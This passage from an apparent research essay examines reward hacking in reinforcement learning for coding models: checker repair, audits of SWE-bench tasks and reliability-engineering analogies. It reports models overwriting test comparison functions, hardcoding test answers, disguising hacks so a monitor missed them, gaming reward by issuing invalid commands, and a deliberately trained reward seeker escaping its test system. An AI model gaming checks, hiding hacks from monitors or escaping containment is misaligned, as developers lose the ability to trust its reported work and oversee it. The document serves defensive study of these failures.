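On 102 command-line tasks, this treatment cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks from 69.9% to 12.1%, although a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had made the repairs. When Opus 5 could read the checker, its success rate fell from 99.3% but was still 63.1%. A policy in training usually can't read the checker, but it may make thousands of attempts, while this test allowed three per task. The 12.1% may therefore understate the risk during training.

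Repeating the attack after each repair exposed weaknesses that a single repair missed. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks and made a single repair, attackers who could read the checker still succeeded at least 72.5% of the time. In a task about a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, the attacker responded to the first repairs by replacing the comparison function, which checked the results, with one that did nothing. The repairing model wrote its own comparison function, the attacker overwrote that too, and the repairing model then put the comparisons directly into the tests. The single repair had left the original comparison function open to attack.

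Without the controls on each change, the repaired checkers were slightly harder to attack, but honest attempts by Opus 5 passed 71.2% of the time instead of 91.2%. Careless repairs had made the checkers too strict, which would also favour any remaining hack during training.

### Tests that reject the right answer

Individual tests carry the same risk. In Rajan's audit, a model wrote tests to block the hacks that an attacker had found in SWE-bench Verified. The reference fix failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on it. One test treated a function that converts special characters into HTML codes as if it did the reverse. Another supplied the same argument twice and crashed.

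A second model's judgment was a poor substitute for running the tests. Rajan used a second model to judge whether each test would block its target hack. Execution could settle 61 of the model's yes answers, and 31 of those were correct. In the run where nobody had first tried the tests on the reference fix, the model classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed one.

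Rajan's later procedure keeps a test only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong fix fails it. This produced verified tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes (89.5%) from a collection of 5,016 training attempts. The two percentages are compatible because 89.5% is the share of wrong fixes for which at least one draft worked, while the other is a share of drafts.

A test that rejects one wrong fix may still give the wrong result on other solutions. Rajan ran the new tests for eight DeepSWE tasks on 437 passing patches from all the models on the leaderboard. The tests rejected the 12 patches already confirmed as wrong and 19 that nobody had reviewed. Those 19 may have the same errors, or the tests may be rejecting correct solutions written another way.

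The new tests also came too late for the model that developers had already fine-tuned on the 5,016 attempts.

### What 404 hours of repair left open

Dan and colleagues relied much more on people to overhaul SWE-Bench Pro. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on it, about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the final audits had flagged. The instructions had to state any behaviour in the reference fix that a hidden test checked, but not how to program it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then wrote a program from the revised text alone. The revision was kept only if the program passed the hidden tests.

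Across all rounds, the project repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89:

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests leave part of the change unchecked | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading machinery or environment | 228 | 19 |
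| Other | 15 | 6 |

The engineers could fix an unstated requirement by adding a sentence. Fixing a weak test suite requires new tests, and they wrote none apart from one added assertion, so they discarded the tasks with weak test suites.

Yet when Rajan attacked 100 of the remaining 642 tasks, 23 were still hackable. One successful patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. On 35 further tasks, an attack passed but Rajan could not tell whether the patch was wrong.

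Dan and colleagues had listed weak tests as the main defect in only 34 of 731 tasks, under 5%, and had removed nearly all of them. They counted each task once, so some tasks listed under other defects may also have had weak tests. Even so, comparing the instructions with the tests seems to have found only a small part of what an attack could expose. The repair was still worthwhile for its main purpose, since the best system now solves 99.4% of the tasks and few of them can still reject correct work.

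### Watching the training run

Checks made before training miss some gaps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic changed the training environments (the tasks and their checkers and workspaces) and resumed training from a version saved before the habit appeared.

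By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including hackable rewards and broken tasks. It reinstated them only after repair. However, human reviewers had dismissed some accurate warnings as false alarms, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

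Sometimes the reward calculation itself needs correcting. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately issuing an invalid command when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor then began counting invalid commands as failures. Jackson and colleagues compare each attempted reward hack to a bug report.

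### Repairing the checker during training

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) built this kind of repair into the training loop. When the system detects a suspicious pass, it lets the attempt keep its reward and sends the task for repair. The reward is kept because a policy that loses reward whenever a monitor flags it may learn to hide the hack. The detector uses what the code does, such as reading a file of stored answers, rather than what the model writes about it.

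A repairing model then proposes a new version of the environment. The system adopts it only if the task description and existing tests remain intact, the hack fails, and known good solutions still pass. False alarms are mostly harmless under these rules. If the flagged attempt was correct, the new version would have to reject it while accepting a known good solution, which is impossible when the two behave alike. The detector raised 448 false alarms in the two runs that Lu and colleagues checked, and none led to a change. The system also copies successful repairs to similar tasks.

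Lu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 tasks with known flaws. The model made 40,960 attempts over 160 steps. "Hacking" below means passing the faulty checker while failing a hidden, accurate one. The last column covers 120 other tasks with unrepaired flaws, where a task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts was correct.

| Response to detected hacks | Hacking during training | Other tasks solved |
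|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a model that reads the reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Remove the task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Penalty, same detector as for repair | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Ignore the attempt, same detector | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair before training, task by task | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training, copied to similar tasks | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training, copied to similar tasks | 0.06% | 46.7% |

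Repair during training reduced hacks from roughly 15,000 to about 25. But a penalty based on the same detector did almost as well, and so did repair before training when the system copied the repairs to similar tasks. The main advantage of repair during training was that the policy learned more. The penalty also affected correct programs that ran slowly, and ignoring flagged attempts left the policy nothing to learn from on some hard tasks.

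The second row shows the concealment that Lu and colleagues wanted to avoid. The policy described loading stored answers as "cache preheating", and the monitoring model soon missed more than 99% of the hacks.

The flaws in these 256 tasks came in eight families of 32, so 11 direct repairs and 341 copied ones were enough to secure all of them. A separate experiment, closer to an ordinary incomplete specification, used 32 tasks that were well protected against tampering but had only two or three test cases each. In one problem, when the input was one less than a power of two, the correct answer was the input's largest divisor other than itself. The only such inputs in the tests were 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The policy returned 1 for every such number, although the answer for 15 is 5.

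The hacking rate here was almost the same with the tampering detector (22.2%) as without it (22.3%). Lu and colleagues added a program that ran passing attempts on new inputs, and the repairing model wrote tests for the cases where the attempts disagreed. Hacking fell to 2.1%, though the share of other tasks solved barely changed.

These results come from one small policy, one random seed per condition and short Python tasks. Before reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues had also fine-tuned the policy on 3,000 examples of hacking, so it was more likely to exploit flaws than many models would be. The advantage of 46.7% over the alternatives is uncertain because another run might have ranked them differently.

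Repair also needs to come early. Lu and colleagues took a policy that had already learned to hack and trained it for 80 more steps on repaired tasks. Hacking on those tasks, where the tricks no longer worked, fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the policy still hacked in 85.7% of its attempts on unrepaired tasks.

### Raising a doubt and closing a gap

A developer who doubts a requirement can ask about it before writing code. A gap in a checker usually becomes visible only after the checker has accepted something wrong from an attacker or the policy. If the policy finds the gap first, at least one update has already reinforced the mistake by the time anyone can see it. A short delay in repairing the gap may do little harm. In Lu and colleagues' runs, hacks took about 70 steps to become common, and repairs that arrived 50 steps late still kept hacking at 0.38%.

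The two forms of correction also get their information about intent from different sources. A customer who answers a question supplies new information, whereas checker repair normally assumes that the reference fix reflects the intent, which it may not. Rajan found 15 cases in training data where the model's patch followed the task description more closely than the reference fix did. In such cases, a test that enforced the reference behaviour would add a defect. Lu and colleagues did not change any task descriptions, and they acknowledge that unclear ones may still need human review.

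On the other hand, an attack can find a gap that nobody suspected. The Tamagotchi teams who could question the customer reported only 39% of the omissions, and people can't ask about an omission they haven't noticed. A checker repair also applies to every later attempt and can extend to hundreds of similar tasks, whereas a conversation helps only the people who hear about it.

False requirements can survive both procedures. Nobody asks about a false statement that goes unnoticed, like the subtler one in Mund and colleagues' experiment. If a reference fix and its tests rely on the same false statement, an attack won't expose it either, because a program that follows the statement counts as correct.

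Letting a policy ask questions doesn't by itself reproduce human clarification, because developers usually ask when they are unsure, while a policy may ask partly to avoid a penalty. Cursor's Composer learned to ask its users questions to avoid risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

### Gaps that nobody detects

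*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that even the complete record of a training run gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the checker accepted. Detecting them therefore requires outside evidence, such as a new test or a second opinion. Comparing attempts on new inputs provides some evidence, but it can miss an error that every attempt shares.

Many undetected gaps may do little damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. It also found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

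Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the number of similar gaps matters too. Their copied repairs secured 192 of the 256 tasks before training, and the policy hardly exploited the 64 left open. When the same repairing model fixed only nine tasks, hacking was as common as with no repair. They think that closing most of the gaps kept hacking too rare to spread. This protection might not last beyond their 160 training steps.

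If hacking does spread, it may affect even tasks with sound specifications. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Qi, Wright and colleagues, describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 real environments it knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test system and attacked other computers. According to the paper, the version before this training never did this. Training only on known hackable environments is an extreme case. But Qi and colleagues consider reward hacking very hard to eliminate from large training runs, and Anthropic suspects that flaws it missed contributed to real incidents in 2026 in which its models entered outside systems. An engineer would have trouble tracing such an incident to a specification defect, because the faulty test suite may have belonged to a different task.

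## Adjusting human defect rates for an optimizer

To carry a human defect rate over to a training run, an engineer has to divide the defects by kind, because developers repair some kinds far more often than others and each kind affects a checker differently. For developers, the calculation for each kind is

human failures = defects × share that nobody repairs

A repair here is anything that keeps the defect out of the finished program, whether or not the developer noticed the problem.

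For an optimizer, the calculation starts from the checker. A gap is a requirement that the checker doesn't enforce, and for gaps

optimizer failures = gaps × share that pay × share of those found and left open

A gap counts as rewarding if exploiting it yields more reward on average than an honest attempt at the same task. The last share covers gaps that the policy finds often enough to learn to exploit them before anyone fixes the checker.

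An optimizer does not have to search for a false rule in the checker, because earning the reward requires following it. If the tests enforce an outdated tax rate, for example, a program has to use that rate to pass. Each false rule therefore causes a failure, provided the policy learns to pass at all.

### An invented example

Suppose inspectors find 100 defects in a requirements document: 60 ambiguous or clumsy wordings, 30 omissions and 10 false rules. These numbers and the rates that follow are invented. Developers repair 98% of the wording defects, 80% of the omissions and 25% of the false rules.

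A laboratory then turns the document into tests. The tests apply the intended meaning of every unclear sentence, so unclear wording doesn't affect the checker, but they keep all the omissions and false rules. The policy can exploit 40% of the omissions for higher reward, and it finds 95% of those before anyone fixes them. The last column shows the result if only 10% of the omissions can be exploited this way.

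| Kind of defect | Defects | Human failures | Optimizer failures if 40% of omissions pay | Optimizer failures if 10% pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 60 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Omissions | 30 | 6.0 | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| False rules | 10 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Total | 100 | 14.7 | 21.4 | 12.9 |

If 40% of the omissions can be exploited for higher reward, the optimizer causes 46% more failures than the developers did, but if only 10% can, it causes 13% fewer. The document and the developers' record are the same in both cases, so the engineer can't predict from the human data which total to expect. The optimizer and the developers cause equal numbers of failures when about 16.5% of the omissions can be exploited.

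That share depends on how often honest attempts pass, so it isn't a fixed property of the document or the tests. The same tests could therefore produce more failures with a weak policy than the human record suggests, and fewer with a strong one.

The calculation also leaves out ordinary oversights. A policy can miss an unwritten requirement even when missing it earns no extra reward, just as a developer can. Suppose the policy overlooks a fifth of the omissions it doesn't exploit, the same share the developers failed to repair. This adds 3.7 failures to the 21.4 and 5.4 to the 12.9, which puts both totals above the developers' 14.7. If exploiting 10% of omissions earns extra reward, the optimizer does better than the developers only if it overlooks fewer than about 7% of the rest.

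### From a document to a checker

People who turn a document into tests remove some of its defects and add others. Dan and colleagues call a coding task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. Test writers can violate either requirement even when the document is flawless, and they can sometimes meet both when it has defects.

Test writers remove defects because, like the developers, they read the specification. If the test writers in the example corrected a quarter of the false rules, as the developers did, the checker would enforce 7.5 false rules instead of 10. Test writers can also fix an omission without noticing it, for example by comparing a sorted list with a stored answer.

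But a test writer who misreads an ambiguous sentence puts a false rule into the checker. The closest measurement of this risk is the Tamagotchi experiment, in which students silently resolved 20% of the ambiguities incorrectly. At that rate, the 60 wording defects in the example would produce 12 false rules, and the optimizer's total would rise from 21.4 to 33.4. This estimate is probably too high for experienced test writers, and many of the 60 defects would be clumsy sentences with only one sensible meaning. Still, a tester may catch a developer's misreading, whereas a policy that follows the tester's own misreading receives full reward.

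Tests can also fail to check what a clear request asks for. In a sample of NVIDIA's training data, Rajan identified nine rewarded patches as wrong fixes. Two came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work from the same original change, so a patch that ignored the reported problem still earned the full reward. Language models also make frequent mistakes when they write tests. Rajan cites a benchmark, SWEPatchTest, in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

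Even a benchmark prepared by experts can contain many mismatches. An early automated audit by Dan and colleagues flagged 387 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (53%) for revision. Some flags concerned difficulty or reward hacking, so not all of them were translation errors. Engineers revised the tasks until about 700 passed a repeat of the audit, but later audits with different methods flagged 200.

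The engineer therefore needs to count gaps in the checker, not in the document. One way is to have a language model attack the checker, but this finds only the gaps that the model can exploit. Rajan also tried a method that doesn't depend on an attacker's skill. For 40 scientific tasks, a program corrupted the correct outputs in known ways, such as scaling values, shuffling rows or replacing numbers with an error value, and then ran them through each task's checker.

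Five of the 40 checkers accepted clearly wrong outputs. One of them checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table. Yet an attacking agent with an hour per task scored zero on the four of these five tasks that it finished. The agent missed gaps that existed, so the formula needs separate terms for how many gaps there are and how many a policy finds. Each attack was a single attempt, and training would give a policy far more.

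### Which way the human figure errs

In the table below, the human figure is the share of defects of each kind that caused failures when people wrote the software.

| Kind of defect | Human figure as a forecast for an optimizer | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | Too high if the tests apply the intended meaning, too low if the test writer misread it | A test applies one meaning, right or wrong | Moderate for people, from a handful of projects. Nobody has measured it for optimizers |
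| Omission | Too low if the gap pays, recurs across tasks and stays open. Otherwise about right or too high | Training reinforces an exploit only if it earns extra reward | Fairly strong that both outcomes occur, though mostly from small models. Weak on how often each occurs |
| False statement | Too low for errors that people would notice, about right for plausible ones | The checker enforces the error, while people correct only what they notice | Weak for people, from one student experiment with two false statements. For the checker, it follows from how rewards work |
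| Over-strict test | Too high for direct failures, but the test can make omissions more dangerous | It withholds reward from good work, which makes hacks pay better by comparison | Strong that such tests are common, moderate that they mainly slow learning, weak on the indirect effect |

The indirect effect of over-strict tests could be large. Suppose that only 10% of the omissions in the example are worth exploiting at first, and that new tests then reject many honest solutions. If this raises the share worth exploiting to 40%, total failures rise from 12.9 to 21.4, even though the policy learns nothing wrong directly from the new tests. A forecast that handles each kind of defect separately would miss this effect.

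When people already repair nearly all ambiguous wording, even a large relative error in the human figure for it barely changes the total. In the example, that figure is 1.2 failures and the optimizer has none, so the total is off by only 1.2. Omissions deserve most of an engineer's attention because they are numerous and the human figure for them can be too high or too low.

### How failure rates depend on use

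Reliability engineers have long dealt with a similar problem, because how often a program with a given set of faults fails depends on how people use it. In training, the checker corresponds to that program. Its inputs are the programs that the policy submits, and it fails when it passes an incorrect one.

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes an operational profile as a quantitative account of how a system will be used, which in practice is a list of possible inputs and how often each occurs. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, recommended choosing test cases at random in the same proportions, so that the failure rate in testing would match the rate in service. They noted that software never fails if nobody runs it. The specification defect rates measured with human developers also come from a kind of profile, the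 programs that cooperative developers tend to write.

The best-known evidence on this is Ed Adams's 1984 study of failures in nine widely used IBM products. According to *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020), Adams's data are among the few that include usage, because IBM charged customers by how much they used their machines. Most other fault records don't give the number of users or any similar measure. Records of specification defects likewise seldom include how many chances people had to misread a requirement.

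Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, tabulated Adams's results. About a third of the faults appeared on average once in 5,000 years of use, and this proportion hardly varied between products. Faults that appeared at most once in 1,580 years accounted for 61.6% of the fixes but only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would see. The most frequent faults accounted for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures.

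If a search ignored ordinary use and was as likely to hit a rare fault as a common one, 61.6% of its failures would come from faults that cause 2.9% of the failures among users. Cobb and Mills criticised tests designed to cover every path through the code because they ignore ordinary use in this way. They calculated that tests modelled on real use were 21 times as effective at extending the time between failures.

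The IBM data show that most faults can be harmless as long as use stays the same, so a specification's defect rate may greatly overstate the trouble that people will have. But the data also show how many faults remain for a search to find if it doesn't follow normal patterns of use.

The formulas above count how many defects lead to failures but not how often each failure happens. A trained policy might exploit one gap in thousands of programs and another in only three. The 11.4 in the example is the number of exploited gaps, so an engineer estimating the number of bad programs would have to weight each gap by how often the policy exploits it.

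### When an opponent chooses the inputs

Engineers who use operational profiles assume that inputs arrive more or less at random, but security engineers can't assume this. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) compares a network under an enemy's control to a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment, and contrasts it with "Murphy's" computer, on which things go wrong only by accident.

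One of their cases is a cash-machine fraud at a large British bank. The bank wanted its machines to work while the central computers were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card writer changed the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdrew their money with his own PIN. Honest customers don't rewrite their cards, so years of ordinary use would not have exposed the omission.

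Another omission went unnoticed in a published security protocol, a fixed exchange of messages between computers. In a design from 1982, Alice sends Bob a secret key that she has signed and then locked so that only Bob can open it. The signed part doesn't name Bob as the recipient, so he can unlock it, lock it again for Charlie and pretend to Charlie that he is Alice until the message expires. The protocol has only three messages, but nobody spotted the flaw for 12 years. A similar flaw in a protocol that Needham had helped to design lasted 17 years. Adding the missing names fixed both protocols.

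These flaws resemble the missing clause in the sorting specification, because everyone who used the protocol as intended behaved as though the names were there. The long delays also show that hostile conditions don't guarantee quick discovery. In the banking and electricity-meter systems that Anderson surveyed, most actual security failures came from people exploiting simple blunders. This is some reason to expect a policy to exploit mostly easy gaps too.

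### Where the analogy fails

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) examines which ideas from reliability would still work for deliberate attacks. Several of the differences it identifies between reliability and security also apply to training, although a policy does not closely resemble either an ordinary user or a criminal.

Reliability engineers usually measure failures per hour of use. Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security by the attacker's effort instead, for example as the probability that a system withstands a given amount of effort, which could include money, time and skill. For a checker, the natural equivalent is the number of attempts by a particular policy. A statement that "40% of these gaps get exploited" means little without that number.

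They also doubted that a threatened system ever has a fixed operational profile, since attackers drop methods that fail and invent methods that nobody had listed in advance. Reinforcement learning also changes the profile during training. Once a reliability engineer has measured a new group of customers, the adjusted failure rate may hold for years, whereas an adjusted rate for a policy can be out of date after a few hundred updates.

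Littlewood and colleagues noted that some weaknesses, once exploited, allow many more break-ins with little extra effort. A hack that works on many tasks spreads in much the same way, and random use has no counterpart to this either.

In other respects a policy is less dangerous than an attacker. An attacker guessing passwords learns from every wrong guess, because it leaves fewer to try, but a policy trained on a pass-or-fail reward learns nothing about a task if all its attempts fail. A policy can also earn full reward for honest work, whereas an attacker gains nothing by using a system honestly, so security experience will tend to overstate the risk on tasks the policy can already do.

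### A single multiplier

Reliability theory shows why we can't adjust human defect rates for an optimizer by multiplying them all by how much worse optimizers do on average. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) worked out how a worst-case estimate of a program's failure rate should change when its use changes. He assumed that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault. For each block of code, he divided how often the block runs in the new use by how often it ran in testing. The overall factor is the average of these ratios, weighted by the length of each block, so it depends on the program and how its use changes.

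Bishop applies this to a program with three blocks of ten lines. The first block always runs, followed by either the left or the right branch. If 99% of the tests took the left branch and 1% took the right, but real use is evenly divided, the right branch runs 50 times as often as it did in testing, the left about half as often, and the first block equally often. These ratios (50, 0.505 and 1) average about 17.2, so the estimate rises 17-fold.

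If the tests had been split evenly, the factor would be 1 whichever branch people used. If 70% of the tests and all real use took the same branch, the factor would fall to 0.81. The same program can therefore need a large increase, a small decrease or no change, depending on where the testing was concentrated.

The factor in the invented example is also an average, so it depends on the mix of defects. When 40% of the omissions are rewarding to exploit, the optimizer has no wording failures, 1.9 times the human number of omission failures and 1.33 times the human number of failures from false rules. Weighting these ratios by the number of human failures of each kind gives 1.46. With the same repair rates and rewards, the factor would be 1.67 for a document with 20 wording defects, 70 omissions and 10 false rules, and 1.05 for one with 90 wording defects, 5 omissions and 5 false rules.

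An engineer might settle for multiplying the human defect rate by a factor that is always high enough. Bishop's *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto* gives such a rule for nuclear protection systems, which have to respond to a known list of plant incidents. The failure probability in service is at most the failure probability in testing times the largest ratio of any incident's real frequency to its test frequency. For specifications, that ratio may have no limit. Perhaps no developer in any recorded project has answered a request for a sorting program with one that returns an empty list. The human frequency would then be zero, and no finite multiplier could cover an optimizer that does it every time.

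The nuclear case suggests a practical remedy. According to Bishop, adding tests for unlikely incidents makes the estimate less sensitive to changes in use. An engineer could similarly add tests for programs that no sensible developer would write.

Measured hacking rates vary widely between sets of tasks, even for the same model. One model hacked 23% of the tasks Rajan sampled from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro but only 1.5% of a collection of scientific tasks. If the human defect rates for the two were equal, a multiplier that suited the scientific tasks would be about 15 times too small for SWE-Bench Pro.

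### Objections from both sides

If most gaps can't be exploited for more reward, the formula understates failures only slightly, even for a search strong enough to find every gap eventually. In the example, raising the share found from 95% to 100% adds only 0.6 failures when 40% of the omissions can be exploited for more reward, and less than 0.2 when 10% can. Zhang's leaky tests did little harm for the same reason.

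The objection is stronger when applied to the quality of the exploits. A better search may find a hack that always works where a weaker one found a hack that usually failed, so exploiting a gap could start to earn more reward than solving the task honestly. Greater ability also raises the honest pass rate, which makes hacking less advantageous. It is unclear from the evidence which effect will grow faster, and the answer probably differs between easy and hard tasks.

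The formula can also account for laboratories repairing their checkers, which might close gaps before they matter. If repairs cut the share of rewarded gaps that the policy exploited from 95% to 39%, the optimizer would have 14.7 failures, the same as the developers. Some repair methods in the controlled experiments did far better than that, at least on small tasks with recurring flaws. But such repairs mostly leave false rules in place, so even with every gap closed, the example would still have 10 failures, compared with the developers' 7.5 from false rules.

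A more basic objection is that nobody knows the inputs to this adjustment. Records of human projects, even ones as detailed as the Bosch log, rarely include both the number of defects of each kind and the number of failures they caused. No published dataset seems to track the same defects through a human project and then a training run.

An engineer can still estimate several of the inputs before a long run. Testing with spoiled outputs and attacks gives a lower limit on the number of gaps. A short trial run shows how often honest attempts and each known exploit pass, and comparing these rates shows whether the exploit gives an advantage. Both rates have to be measured on the same tasks, because Rajan's attacker found gaps mainly where honest attempts also did well.

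Because of the remaining uncertainty, the forecast should be a range. With the invented figures, an engineer who knew only that 10% to 40% of the omissions would raise the optimizer's reward if exploited would have to forecast between 12.9 and 21.4 failures, excluding ordinary oversights. That range includes the human figure of 14.7, so the engineer could not yet say whether the optimizer would do better or worse than the developers. Measuring how often exploiting an omission raises reward would narrow the range more than inspecting the document again.
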